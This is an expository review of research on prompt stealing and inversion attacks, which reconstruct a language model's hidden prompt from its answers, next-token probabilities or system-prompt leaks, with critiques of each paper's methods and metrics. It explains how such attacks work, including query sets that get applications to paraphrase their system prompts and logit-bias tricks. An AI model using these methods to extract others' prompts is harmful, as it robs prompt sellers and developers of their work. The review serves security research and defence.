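# Prompt stealing attacks: reconstructing a language model's prompt from its answer

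## What prompt stealing is and how it differs from prompt leaking

A prompt is the text that a person gives a large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, to get an answer. In prompt stealing, an attacker who has seen a model's answer but not the prompt behind it tries to write a prompt that would do the same job. The hidden prompt is called the target prompt, and the attacker's version is called the reconstructed prompt.

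Suppose someone has ChatGPT write a five-minute stand-up routine about Vladimir Putin and posts it on Reddit without the prompt. A reader can copy the jokes, but with the prompt they could also get a new routine after next week's news or swap in a different politician. In *On the Effectiveness of Prompt Stealing Attacks on In-The-Wild Prompts*, Tan, Shen and colleagues treat this as the ordinary setting for the attack. They say people share outputs on sites such as Reddit and Discord, usually name the model they used, and often withhold the prompt to protect their work.

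### Why prompts are worth money

Some of that work is for sale on PromptBase, one of the largest prompt marketplaces. *PRSA* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the site offers more than 130,000 prompts. Tan and colleagues found prices there between $2.99 and $16.99, and ten top sellers who had each sold more than 2,400 prompts and taken in more than $10,000. In February, PromptBase (2026) announced that it would also offer a subscription with ten downloads, for $14 a month on an annual plan or $19 month by month. The seller gets $1 per download. The company pitched the plan to sellers as a way to earn something from prompts that rarely sell, so many listings probably bring in very little. Reconstructing one prompt saves a thief only a few dollars, so the danger to a seller is someone who reconstructs prompts in bulk or resells the copies.

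A marketplace listing shows a description, a category, the model version and one sample input with its output. Buyers need the sample to judge the prompt, and an attacker can start reconstructing the prompt from it. Most of these prompts are templates with a slot for the buyer's own input, such as a product name, so a useful copy has to work for other inputs too. If the sample is about a smartphone, for example, the copy also has to work for a laptop.

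Money is only one motive for prompt stealing. Sha and Zhang (2024), in *Prompt Stealing Attacks Against Large Language Models*, suggest that reconstructed prompts could also help people detect machine-written text or produce jailbreak prompts, which get a model to ignore its safety rules. They did not test either use.

### From images to text

Prompt stealing attacks first targeted image generators. In *Prompt Stealing Attacks Against Text-to-Image Generation Models*, Shen, Qu and colleagues (2023) looked at marketplaces where customers browse sample images and buy the prompt that produced one they like. They estimated that the top 50 sellers on PromptBase had sold about 45,000 prompts in nine months for $186,525, or roughly $4 each.

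Image prompts usually start with a subject ("cozy enchanted treehouse in ancient forest"), followed by modifiers such as "diffuse lighting". The prompts that Shen and colleagues collected had eleven modifiers on average. Their attack used one trained model to infer the subject and another to detect the modifiers, then joined the results. *Prompt stealing* still often refers to the theft of image prompts. For example, *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, describes it as a threat to text-to-image models in particular.

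Zeyang Sha and Yang Zhang, from the same group at CISPA, a German research centre for information security, applied the idea to text in February 2024. Nine days later, a team at Zhejiang University and Stony Brook University posted *PRSA* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024), a paper with almost the same title. Both teams claimed to be first. *PRSA* points out that a language model's prompt is harder to steal because it can have a much more complicated meaning than an image prompt, which is a topic plus modifiers.

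### What the attacker knows

Sha and Zhang assume that the attacker has an answer and knows which model wrote it, but knows nothing about the target prompt. They argue that the attacker would know the model because most answers on the internet come with its name. The attacker sends nothing to the target application, and there need not be one, since a single answer on a web page is enough. The attacker does need a language model of their own, because the method has ChatGPT draft a prompt and then adds what separate classifiers have inferred. The prompt's owner can't notice any of this because it all happens on the attacker's side.

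The attacker has two goals. One is to recover the prompt's "parameters", meaning its type and a few details such as the role it assigns. The other is to produce a reconstructed prompt that resembles the target in meaning and structure and also leads the model to a similar answer. (In Sha and Zhang's own vocabulary the target is the "original prompt" and the reconstruction the "reversed prompt".)

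They sort prompts into three types. A direct prompt only asks the question or states the task, such as "Why do humans have different colored eyes?" A role-based prompt first tells the model to act as someone. In their example, the model plays an etymologist whose first job is to trace the origin of the word "pizza". An in-context prompt puts worked examples before the question. Their example gives a list of numbers with the claim that the odd ones add up to an even number. It shows that 17, 9 and 13 add up to 39, marks the claim false, and then gives the model a new list to judge.

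This typology is based on a questionnaire of ten frequent ChatGPT users, which is weak evidence for the claim that most prompts fall into these three types. The types can also overlap, since a prompt may assign a role and then give worked examples. They also omit much of a prompt's content. For example, the etymologist prompt asks the model to explain how the word's meaning has changed over time, and an attacker who correctly inferred "role-based, etymologist" would still have to find that instruction another way.

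### Stealing and leaking

Many applications built on language models have a system prompt, hidden instructions that the developer writes and the application places before every user's message. Prompt leaking usually targets these instructions. The attacker sends the application messages crafted to make it print them.

Yang and colleagues distinguish the two attacks by whether the attacker needs to interact with the application. Leaking requires interaction, so it can't be used on a marketplace that displays only a sample, whereas stealing works from the sample. The distinction is a little blurry in practice, because when they apply their stealing method to chat applications, they also have to send some questions to get an answer to analyse.

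The two attacks also give the attacker different material. A successful leak reveals the prompt itself, word for word or close to it. In stealing, the attacker has an ordinary answer that carries only traces of the prompt, such as the topic, tone and layout. This changes what counts as success. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) scores leaks by how much of the hidden text the attacker extracts verbatim, although its definition of leakage also covers a paraphrase with the same meaning. Stealing usually aims for a reconstructed prompt that makes the model behave as the target prompt does. That is enough for someone who wants to launch a rival product, but not for someone who wants a password that a developer left in the system prompt, because reasoning about an ordinary answer is unlikely to recover a random string.

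The defences differ for the same reason. Against leaking, developers can screen incoming messages, block replies that overlap with the hidden prompt, or rewrite the prompt to make it harder to extract. Nayan and colleagues add a detector that checks a series of messages for suspicious patterns. These tools can detect almost nothing of Sha and Zhang's attack, because it involves no message to screen and an answer can reveal what the prompt asked for without repeating its text. The defender has to change either the answer or the prompt so that the answer reveals less, and both changes may make the answer worse for honest readers.

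Prompt leaking remains very common. In *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested 200 applications on each of six commercial platforms, including OpenAI's GPT Store. They extracted system prompts from 1,064 of the 1,200 applications, and the rate on each platform was between 81% and 93.5%. Where they could, they asked the developer to confirm the leak. Otherwise, they counted a leak if the same query produced consistent text in at least seven of ten tries and two researchers agreed. The second method provides weaker evidence because a model could in principle repeat the same invented text, but a large share of the extracted prompts would have to be invented for leaking to be uncommon.

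About 52% of the developers whose applications leaked had included an instruction against revealing the prompt. This is hard to reconcile with the 2025 *PRSA* paper, also with Yang as first author, which states that protective instructions easily mitigate leaking. The figure shows that such instructions fail often, but it doesn't show how much they help, because it covers only the applications that leaked.

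Published descriptions sometimes confuse the two attacks. Sha and Zhang's attacker reads a finished answer, but *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) says they extracted prompts "through strategic interactions with LLM applications". The survey's formal definition similarly assumes that the attacker can query the model while the hidden prompt is in place. A developer who relied on that account might wrongly expect query monitoring to stop the attack.

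### Measuring a reconstruction

Two prompts can ask for the same thing in different words, so researchers score meaning and wording separately. For meaning they use embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity then compares the directions of two vectors *a* and *b*:

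cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The top of the fraction is the dot product, which is the sum of the products of matching entries. Dividing by the product of the two vectors' lengths means that only direction counts. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and each length is 5, so the score is 24/25, or 0.96. For (3, 4) and (−4, 3), which are at a right angle, the score is 0. Scores range from −1 to 1, and 1 means the vectors point the same way.

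Sha and Zhang measure both prompt similarity and answer similarity. Prompt similarity is the cosine between the embeddings of the target prompt and the reconstructed prompt. Answer similarity is the cosine between the embeddings of the answers the two prompts produce. They consider answer similarity the better measure because the point of stealing a prompt is to get similar answers.

That measure is reasonable if the attacker wants one more answer like the first, but a useless prompt can also score well on it. A prompt that included the whole answer and told the model to repeat it would score close to 1 while revealing nothing about the target prompt. Running the reconstructed prompt on new inputs would expose this problem, and Yang and colleagues criticize Sha and Zhang for not checking whether their reconstructions work in other contexts.

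The common scores for similarity of wording come from machine translation research. BLEU measures how many of the words and short word sequences in the reconstructed prompt also occur in the target. METEOR also counts synonyms and words with the same stem ("joke" and "joking") as matches, and factors in how much of the target the reconstruction covers. Both scores run from 0 to 1. Exact match, which suits leaking better, counts a success only when the texts are identical.

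The stand-up routine shows how far these scores can diverge. Tan and colleagues report a target prompt of about a hundred words that asks for five minutes of satire on Putin, Russia and Ukraine. It specifies familiar cultural references, recent news and a Russian audience tired of propaganda. The reconstructed prompt is a single sentence requesting stand-up material that mocks Putin and Russian politics. The two prompts have a cosine similarity of 0.892, but a BLEU score of 0.020 and a METEOR score of 0.052.

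A good paraphrase also gets low wording scores, so those scores alone would not matter much to a thief. But this reconstruction has also lost the audience, the running time, Ukraine and the instruction to use recent events, which is most of what the prompt's author put in, and the cosine similarity hardly reflects the loss. Evaluations of the image attacks had a similar problem. In August 2026, *The Prompt Stealing Fallacy*, by Deng, Li and colleagues, re-tested those attacks with measures that give weight to the modifiers and to the style of the resulting image, and found them less effective than earlier papers had reported.

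Cosine scores from different papers are also hard to compare. Sha and Zhang computed theirs with a sentence transformer, a model built for embedding sentences, while Tan and colleagues used embeddings from Mistral-7B, a general language model. Different embedding models can give the same pair of texts different scores, so a 0.8 in one paper may be a closer match than a 0.8 in the other.

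## How the attack infers the prompt's type and rebuilds its text

Sha and Zhang's attack has two stages. The first is the parameter extractor, a set of classifiers that predict from an answer what type of prompt produced it. They also predict the role if the prompt is role-based, or the number of worked examples if it is in-context. The second stage is the prompt reconstructor, in which ChatGPT drafts a prompt from the answer and the attacker adds a role or examples to match the prediction.

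### The questions and their three versions

To train the classifiers, Sha and Zhang needed answers whose prompts they already knew, so they sent the models ordinary questions from two public collections. Askari, Kanoulas and colleagues (2023) assembled one of these, RetrievalQA, for *Generating Synthetic Documents for Cross-Encoder Re-Rankers*, which tested whether ChatGPT's answers could help train search tools. About 70% of RetrievalQA's 24,322 questions come from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and the rest cover medicine, finance and Wikipedia topics. The other collection, Alpaca-GPT4, contains instructions for a wide range of tasks.

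Sha and Zhang used a random sample of prompts because querying ChatGPT took time and money. They apparently sampled 600 from each collection, though their wording could also mean 600 in total. They trained on 500 of the RetrievalQA prompts and tested on the rest and on the Alpaca-GPT4 sample. Either way, at most 100 RetrievalQA prompts were left for testing, so differences of a few points between scores mean little.

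The researchers used each question as a direct prompt and expanded it into the other two types, role-based and in-context. For the role-based version, they showed ChatGPT a list of 15 roles from their questionnaire of ChatGPT users, including legal advisor, financial advisor, health information provider and sports analyst, and asked which role suited the question. For the in-context version, they put other randomly chosen questions and their answers before the question.

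This makes the in-context prompts strange. Sha and Zhang define such prompts as having examples that should resemble the task, as in the puzzle about odd numbers, but here a question about income tax might follow two examples about dinosaurs.

### Three classifiers

All three classifiers are versions of BERT, an older and much smaller language model from Google that researchers often adapt to sort texts into categories. The first predicts from an answer whether the prompt was direct, role-based or in-context. If the prediction is role-based, a second classifier predicts which of the 15 roles was used. If it is in-context, a third predicts the number of examples from four options. A direct prompt needs no further step.

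Sha and Zhang trained the classifiers on ChatGPT's answers to RetrievalQA questions, then tested them on new questions and on answers from LLaMA, a language model from Meta. LLaMA couldn't take long prompts, so they left out in-context prompts for that model, and the type classifier had only two options. The table gives the share of correct guesses.

| Classifier | Chance | ChatGPT, RetrievalQA | ChatGPT, Alpaca-GPT4 | LLaMA, RetrievalQA | LLaMA, Alpaca-GPT4 |
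|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of prompt | 0.333 (LLaMA: 0.500) | 0.833 | 0.811 | 0.884 | 0.855 |
| Role | 0.067 | 0.732 | 0.695 | 0.711 | 0.673 |
| Number of examples | 0.250 | 0.614 | 0.601 | not tested | not tested |

The type classifier seems to do better on LLaMA than on ChatGPT, but the task was easier on LLaMA. If guessing scores 0 and perfect classification scores 1, its RetrievalQA scores are nearly the same, at 0.77 for LLaMA and 0.75 for ChatGPT. Accuracy drops only slightly on Alpaca-GPT4, so the classifiers did not just learn the quirks of one dataset.

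The type result is fairly convincing. All three versions use the same questions, so the classifier can't infer the prompt's type from an answer's topic and must be using some other difference between the answers. Sha and Zhang don't show what that difference is, and it could be as simple as length or layout.

Training the classifiers also takes only a few hundred questions, and an attacker could collect the answers in an afternoon. On ChatGPT's RetrievalQA answers, the type classifier's accuracy rose from 0.507 with 100 training questions to 0.833 with 500. On Alpaca-GPT4, most of the improvement came by 300 questions, when accuracy was 0.793.

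Errors add up when one classifier depends on another. For ChatGPT's RetrievalQA answers, the complete extractor gets both the type and the detail right 69.3% of the time. That is close to the roughly 65% expected from the separate scores if the three types are equally common and the errors are independent.

Sha and Zhang compare the hierarchy with a single classifier that chooses among 20 categories (one for direct prompts, 15 for roles and four for numbers of examples). The single classifier scored 0.234, and they conclude that the hierarchy is necessary. But if the three types are equally common, always answering "direct" would score 0.333. The single classifier did worse than that, so it probably failed to train properly, and outperforming it is weak evidence for the hierarchy.

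### Detecting the role or the topic

The extractor's accuracy at picking the right role out of 15 fell to roughly chance when Sha and Zhang assigned the roles to questions at random instead of letting ChatGPT match them. This casts doubt on the meaning of what looks like the extractor's best result, an accuracy of 0.732 on ChatGPT's RetrievalQA answers. With random assignment, that accuracy fell to 0.087, and in the other three combinations of model and collection it fell to between 0.031 and 0.091. Guessing would give 0.067.

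They think this matters little for the attack, because people normally choose a role that suits their question. They also take it as a sign that a suitable role, unlike a random one, improves the model's answer in ways the classifier can detect.

A simpler explanation is that the classifier may be detecting the topic of the question, though this is an untested inference. For example, ChatGPT matches a question about mortgages with the financial advisor, so that becomes the correct label. The answer discusses mortgages, so a classifier that has learned to associate mortgages with financial advisors will get the label right even if the role did not change the answer. Most of the 15 roles correspond to subject areas, such as law, health, politics and sport, which makes this association easy to learn. When a sports analyst may be answering the mortgage question, the topic no longer reveals the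 role, so accuracy should fall to about chance, as it did.

The experiment lacks a control in which ChatGPT answers the same questions without any role and the classifier tries to predict the same role labels from those answers. If the classifier still scored about 0.73, the role sentence would have contributed almost nothing to the score. A much lower score would mean that the answers do contain information about the role.

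Omitting this kind of control has misled researchers in a neighbouring field. Das, Zhang and Tramèr tested attacks that try to tell whether a text was in a model's training data in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024). On eight datasets, simple classifiers that never consulted the model beat the best published attacks. One dataset used Wikipedia pages from before 2017 as training texts and pages from after the start of 2023 as the comparison. With false alarms held to 5%, the best attack found 43.2% of the training texts, while a classifier that used only the words in each text found 94.7%. The classifier could distinguish the two groups because their pages came from different periods, and a classifier here may similarly infer the role from the topic.

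BERT classifiers are also prone to this kind of mistake. In *The Topic Confusion Task*, Altakrori, Cheung and Fung (2021) trained classifiers to recognise who wrote *Guardian* articles, then swapped the topics between two groups of writers for the test. A BERT classifier got only 33% right. In about 70% of its errors, it chose someone from the group that had covered the article's topic in training, compared with about 55% for random errors. A classifier that used patterns of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech got 72% right. The researchers trained the BERT classifier on few articles and adjusted only its last layer, so a more thoroughly trained version might have done better.

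Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, gave language models personas in a simulated social network and then tried to identify each agent's persona from its posts. They succeeded 73% to 83% of the time with methods that capture topic, but only 22% of the time with one designed to capture style alone. They conclude that a persona shows mainly in what an agent writes about. The comparison with Sha and Zhang's test is imperfect because these agents' personas influenced which topics they chose, whereas in a question-and-answer test the question sets the topic. Style also carried some information about the persona, since 22% is about ten times better than chance for 43 personas.

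Roles affect answers in other experiments too. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, gave 162 personas to seven models and found that results varied more between personas than between 30 ways of saying "a helpful assistant". This held for both factual questions and questions about beliefs and values. A role therefore probably leaves some trace that a better classifier might find. It is unclear whether Sha and Zhang retrained their classifier on the randomly assigned roles. If they did not, the low score shows that the original classifier had learned to rely on topic, but it doesn't show that the traces of the role are too faint to use.

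Guessing the role from the topic can still help an attacker when the topic suggests the role, but the attacker may not need the role classifier to do it. Sha and Zhang created the labels by asking ChatGPT which role suited each question, and an attacker could ask the same about the draft prompt. Neither method would recover a role that the topic does not suggest, such as a legal advisor commenting on a football match. An unexpected role may be the part of a prompt that its author most wants to keep secret.

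### Drafting the prompt and adding to it

Reconstruction begins with a request to ChatGPT: "What question are you asked if you can generate the following answer?" The attacker pastes in the answer, and ChatGPT's reply is the draft prompt. What happens next depends on the extractor:

- If it has guessed a direct prompt, the draft is the finished reconstruction.
- If it has guessed a role-based prompt, the attacker adds "Assume you are a" and the predicted role.
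- If it has guessed an in-context prompt, the attacker asks ChatGPT for the predicted number of questions and answers similar to the draft, and adds them to it.

ChatGPT's tendency to reuse words from the question makes the prompt easier to draft. Askari and colleagues found that 34.6% of the words in a question also appeared in ChatGPT's answer, compared with 25.5% for human answers. They suspect this is because ChatGPT often repeats the question and writes longer answers.

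Sha and Zhang give the example of a direct target prompt, "Where do movies find newborn babies?" The asker adds that they had always assumed the babies were fake, or that some woman lent the film-makers hers. ChatGPT drafted "How are newborn babies portrayed in movies and television shows?" from the answer. This draft needs no additions because the target prompt is direct. If the extractor had wrongly guessed "role-based" and "movie/artwork advisor", the reconstruction would also have told the model to assume that role.

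The draft has the right subject, but it is a question about how films portray the babies, not where they come from. It mentions television, which is not in the target and presumably came from the answer, and it omits the asker's two guesses. It also loses the chatty tone, although Sha and Zhang write that their method "perfectly imitated" the structure and tone of the original prompts.

Sha and Zhang also tried telling ChatGPT to act as a "prompt reconstructor" and, separately, first showing it a different answer together with the prompt behind it. Average prompt similarity for direct prompts was 0.832 with the plain request, 0.865 with the role and 0.813 with the example. For the question about babies, assigning the role produced a longer draft, which added a question about the restrictions on each method of portraying them. All three drafts kept films and newborn babies, which they regard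 as the key content, but left out the question of where the babies come from.

### What the added role and examples contribute

Sha and Zhang tested whether the extractor improves the reconstruction by comparing the full attack with the draft prompt alone. The two are identical for direct prompts. On ChatGPT's answers, the drafts for direct prompts scored 0.832 for prompt similarity and 0.768 for answer similarity on RetrievalQA, and 0.817 and 0.754 on Alpaca-GPT4. The table shows the results for the other two prompt types.

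| Target prompts | Prompt similarity, draft only | Prompt similarity, full attack | Answer similarity, draft only | Answer similarity, full attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-based, ChatGPT, RetrievalQA | 0.785 | 0.803 | 0.616 | 0.703 |
| Role-based, ChatGPT, Alpaca-GPT4 | 0.792 | 0.799 | 0.658 | 0.699 |
| Role-based, LLaMA, RetrievalQA | 0.802 | 0.745 | 0.743 | 0.756 |
| Role-based, LLaMA, Alpaca-GPT4 | 0.711 | 0.773 | 0.695 | 0.732 |
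| In-context, ChatGPT, RetrievalQA | 0.450 | 0.501 | 0.712 | 0.523 |
| In-context, ChatGPT, Alpaca-GPT4 | 0.489 | 0.562 | 0.615 | 0.562 |

Adding a role brings the answers closer to the originals in all four cases. The largest gain is on ChatGPT's RetrievalQA answers, where answer similarity rises from 0.616 to 0.703, and the smallest is 0.013. A role that the classifier guessed from the topic can still change the answer once it is in the prompt, so these gains are consistent with the topic explanation. Prompt similarity improves less consistently. It rises by less than 0.02 for ChatGPT, a smaller gain than from rewording the request for a draft, and it falls for LLaMA's RetrievalQA answers.

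For in-context prompts, adding examples to the draft lowers answer similarity from 0.712 to 0.523 on RetrievalQA and from 0.615 to 0.562 on Alpaca-GPT4. An attacker who wants a similar answer would do better to use the draft without them.

Sha and Zhang nevertheless count these cases as successes. They explain the low prompt similarity by noting, correctly, that an answer can't reveal examples they had picked at random. They also argue that answer similarity, their preferred measure, is high enough here. But the draft alone scores higher on that measure in both collections, which counts against this part of the method. The invented examples probably pull the new answer away from the original, although Sha and Zhang did not investigate this. Real in-context prompts, with examples that fit the task, might give a different result.

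When Tan and colleagues later tested the attack on prompts from real users, they ran only the drafting step, because training the classifiers would have required adding invented roles and examples to those prompts.

It is hard to judge whether scores of 0.7 or 0.8 are high, because Sha and Zhang give no baseline score for unrelated prompts or unrelated answers, and that baseline depends on the embedding model. In *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?*, Tacheny (2026) compared six embedding models with human ratings of sentence similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. Among pairs with a cosine near 0.8, the average human rating was 0.763 for one model and 0.189 for another. The three sentence transformers in the test had averages of about 0.70 to 0.76. Sha and Zhang used a model of that family, so their prompt similarities of around 0.8 probably reflect real similarity, at least in subject.

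A floor would have been easy to measure. *BERTScore* (2019), which introduced a widely used measure of text similarity, averages the score over a million pairs of random sentences to get a baseline *b*, then converts each score *s* to

(*s* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

If scores are rescaled so that the baseline is 0 and a perfect match is 1, a score of 0.8 becomes 0.75 with a baseline of 0.2, and 0.5 with a baseline of 0.6. Sha and Zhang could have measured the baseline by comparing each target prompt with the reconstruction of a different one. It would probably be higher for role-based prompts than for direct ones, because role-based prompts all begin by assigning a role. The comparisons between the draft and the full attack don't depend on the baseline, so adding examples to in-context prompts lowers the score whatever the baseline is.

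## Trained models that invert outputs into prompts

In Sha and Zhang's attack, classifiers label the prompt and ChatGPT writes its text. Other researchers have trained a single model, an inverter, to write the prompt directly. They call the general problem language model inversion. If *x* is the hidden prompt and *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ are outputs that the target model produced from it, the inverter has to learn

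p(*x* | *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ)

which is the probability of each possible prompt given those outputs. It learns from many known prompts and their outputs, then produces a probable prompt for outputs it has not seen before. Several prompts may fit equally well. The answer "Bogotá" could follow a question about Colombia's capital or about its largest city, and the inverter can only pick the likelier one.

### Inverting probabilities

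*Language Model Inversion* (Morris, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) introduced the problem. A language model generates one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Llama-2, the Meta model attacked in the paper, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The paper's method, which later papers call logit2prompt or logit2text, reconstructs the prompt using the probabilities for the first token after it, rather than the answer's text.

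These numbers carry more information than the text because they cover all the tokens the model did not choose. To show this, Morris and colleagues took 100 Wikipedia passages, replaced one word in the first sentence with a synonym, and compared the next-token probabilities before and after. The exact values still differed when the replaced word was far back in the passage. Much of the difference was in the probabilities of unlikely tokens, which almost never appear in an answer.

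The inverter is a version of T5-base, a small Google model with an encoder that turns its input into vectors and a decoder that writes text from them. T5 takes words as input, so the researchers cut the list of 32,000 probabilities into 42 pieces and converted each into a stand-in for a word. They trained the inverter on Instructions-2M, their collection of 2.33 million prompts. On new prompts from the same collection, it recovered 27% exactly, with a BLEU score of 59 (papers on inversion give BLEU and cosine similarity out of 100). Some misses kept the prompt's form but changed its subject. For example, a question about Steinbeck, *Of Mice and Men* and the Nobel Prize became one about Salinger, *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer.

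Morris and colleagues also trained an inverter to reconstruct a prompt from a single text answer by Llama-2 Chat, the version of Llama-2 tuned for conversation. It recovered no prompts exactly and had a BLEU score of 25.6, compared with 58.3 for the inverter that used probabilities.

Many services don't return the full list of probabilities, and protecting prompts isn't their only reason. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, point out that researchers have used such outputs to uncover hidden details of a model's architecture. An attacker can sometimes reconstruct the list with a setting called logit bias, which raises the score of a chosen token. The attacker finds how large an increase makes that token the model's top choice, and calculates the original score from it. Doing this for the whole vocabulary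 can take hundreds of thousands of queries for one prompt.

### How output2prompt works

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, removed the need for probabilities. (This is Collin Zhang of Cornell, not Yang Zhang of CISPA.) Their method, output2prompt, uses many text answers to the same prompt:

1. The researchers took 30,000 prompts from Instructions-2M and sampled 64 answers to each from Llama-2 Chat, cutting each answer off at 64 tokens. They set the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to a high 1.5 so that the answers would differ.
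2. The encoder of a T5-base model turns each answer into vectors, separately from the others.
3. The decoder takes all the vectors together and writes a prompt, one token at a time.
4. Training adjusts the model to make the true prompt more probable. This took about four hours on one graphics processor.

Encoding the answers separately saves memory. An encoder normally compares every token in its input with every other token, so the memory needed for *n* answers of *l* tokens grows as *n*²*l*² if they are encoded together, but as *nl*² if they are encoded separately. For 64 answers of 64 tokens, separate encoding requires about 262,000 comparisons instead of 16.8 million. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that little would be lost because the answers are independent of one another. The loss was modest. An inverter that encoded the answers together had a BLEU score of 60.6 and recovered 25.0%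 of prompts exactly, compared with 56.8 and 21.1% for one that encoded them separately.

They compared output2prompt with logit2prompt and with a few-shot baseline modelled on Sha and Zhang's attack. (Few-shot means that a chatbot sees a few worked examples first.) These are the results for Llama-2 Chat:

| Method | Cosine similarity | BLEU | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| logit2prompt | 93.5 | 53.4 | 26.6% |
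| Few-shot baseline | 94.1 | 25.9 | 4.0% |
| output2prompt | 96.7 | 56.8 | 21.1% |

Text alone was enough to beat logit2prompt on two of the three measures, but not on exact match. The baseline is a weaker guide to Sha and Zhang's attack because it corresponds only to the drafting step. It shows a chatbot two sets of outputs with their prompts and asks for the prompt behind a third set. It has no type classifier and adds no role or examples afterwards. Its margins of error suggest that Zhang and colleagues ran it on about 50 prompts, in which case its 4.0% exact-match rate is two prompts. Even so, the difference in BLEU is much too large to be chance.

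More answers help, but the benefit levels off. Increasing the number of answers from 64 to 256 raised BLEU by less than one point. Variety among the answers also matters, since lowering the temperature to 1 reduced BLEU to 45.0.

### Recovering system prompts

The attack on Llama-2 Chat assumes that the whole prompt is hidden and each answer comes from it alone. In an application with a system prompt, the hidden text *x* comes before a question *u*ᵢ that the attacker chooses, so each output depends on both. Zhang and colleagues collected 64 outputs with four ordinary requests, which asked the application for 16 short sentences describing itself, 16 questions a user could ask it, 16 situations in which it would be useful, and 16 comparisons with ChatGPT.

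A filter for suspicious messages would probably not block these requests. But they can lead the application to paraphrase its own instructions, so this setting is closer to prompt leaking than an attack on a finished answer is.

To train this inverter, the researchers had GPT-3.5 write system prompts from the names and descriptions of applications in OpenAI's GPT Store. Cosine similarity was 98.1 and BLEU was 36.8 on new prompts made the same way, but 89.9 and 6.4 on 29 real system prompts from the store. The inverter had also learned to write about 200 tokens regardless of the target's length, so its reconstructions of prompts that averaged 433 tokens averaged 204 and must have left out much of the detail.

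### Unfamiliar prompts

The user-prompt inverter also did much worse outside its training collection. On ShareGPT, a set of prompts from ChatGPT conversations that people shared, BLEU fell from 56.9 to 2.5 and almost no reconstructions were exact. Morris and colleagues list ShareGPT as one of the sources of Instructions-2M, so the training data may have included similar prompts.

Cosine similarity on ShareGPT was still 84.2, but a score in the low 80s may mean little more than that the guessed and real prompts share a form or general subject. When Morris and colleagues had GPT-4 guess prompts from lists of likely next tokens, its guesses had a cosine similarity of 79.3 with the same embedding model, even though none was an exact match and the BLEU score was only 6.1.

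Zhang and colleagues also used GPT-4o to judge whether each reconstruction was likely to produce outputs similar to those of the target prompt. It judged this likely for 82.9% of the Instructions-2M prompts but only 43.8% of the ShareGPT prompts. They write that output2prompt succeeds more than 75% of the time on new collections by this measure. But only one of the four new collections they tried, a set of role-based system prompts, exceeded 75% without further training, at 77.2%.

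### One answer or sixty-four

Sha and Zhang's attack needs one answer, which is what a Reddit post usually contains. Zhang and colleagues say their method also covers outputs published by other people, but it uses 64 outputs from the same prompt, and someone who finds a single answer online can't run the hidden prompt again to get the rest.

In *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested both approaches with one answer per prompt, using eight collections of prompts to Llama-2 Chat. For the chatbot approach, they showed GPT-4o four examples. output2prompt had the higher BLEU score (35.3 to 26.8), but the two recovered about the same share of prompts exactly (4.0% and 4.3%). On a collection unlike the training prompts, GPT-4o had the higher BLEU score for all four target models. A trained inverter's advantage thus depends heavily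 on having many answers per prompt and on the prompts resembling those it was trained on.

Zhang and colleagues object that Sha and Zhang's method relies on ChatGPT to reconstruct the prompt. The attacker can't control how well ChatGPT does this, or whether a new version might refuse. A trained inverter runs on the attacker's own computer and can't be withdrawn. The criticism is fair for an attack built on one company's service, but an attacker could send the same request to a downloaded open-weight model. Training output2prompt also depends on other models. The user-prompt inverter needed 1.92 million sampled answers, and GPT-3.5 supplied both the prompts and the outputs for the system-prompt inverter.

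The approaches also treat the prompt's type differently. output2prompt has no labels for roles or numbers of examples, so it can recover these only as part of the prompt's text. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail to recover in-context examples exactly. They also describe a system prompt that tells the model to act as a historian until the user types "CHANGE", and then as a technologist. An attacker who never typed the word would recover only the historian role.

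### Newer methods that need more than text

In June 2025, Nazir and colleagues introduced PILS, which again uses the model's probabilities, but from many steps of the answer instead of one. This helps because some parts of a prompt affect the output only later. In one of their examples, the word "afraid" in the prompt became recoverable several steps into the answer, around the point where the model wrote "fear".

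Using many steps would normally mean handling an enormous number of probabilities, but most of them are redundant. The model computes the whole list from a much shorter vector *h*. For any token *i* and a fixed reference token *r*,

log *p*ᵢ − log *p*ᵣ = (*w*ᵢ − *w*ᵣ) · *h*

where *w*ᵢ is a fixed vector that the model stores for token *i*. If *h* has *D* entries, about *D* well-chosen probabilities are enough to capture what the full list reveals about it. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, that means roughly 4,600 probabilities per step instead of 100,277.

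PILS recovered 51.1% of prompts to Llama-2 Chat exactly. On a separate set of coding prompts, it recovered 60.5%, while output2prompt recovered 16.9%. System prompts were much harder to recover, with BLEU scores of 7.7 and 10.8 on two collections before further training. PILS also transferred less well than output2prompt to a model it had not been trained on. Nazir and colleagues left out cosine similarity because scores in earlier work were so high that they considered the measure saturated. They note that a service can block their attack by removing the logit bias setting.

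*GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) presents SODA, which searches for an input that reproduces the output instead of training an inverter. It needs the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The search starts with an even blend of all possible tokens at each position. SODA runs the blend through the model, measures how far the result is from the observed output, and adjusts the blend to reduce the difference. At each step, it also checks whether using only the leading token at every position would already reproduce the output.

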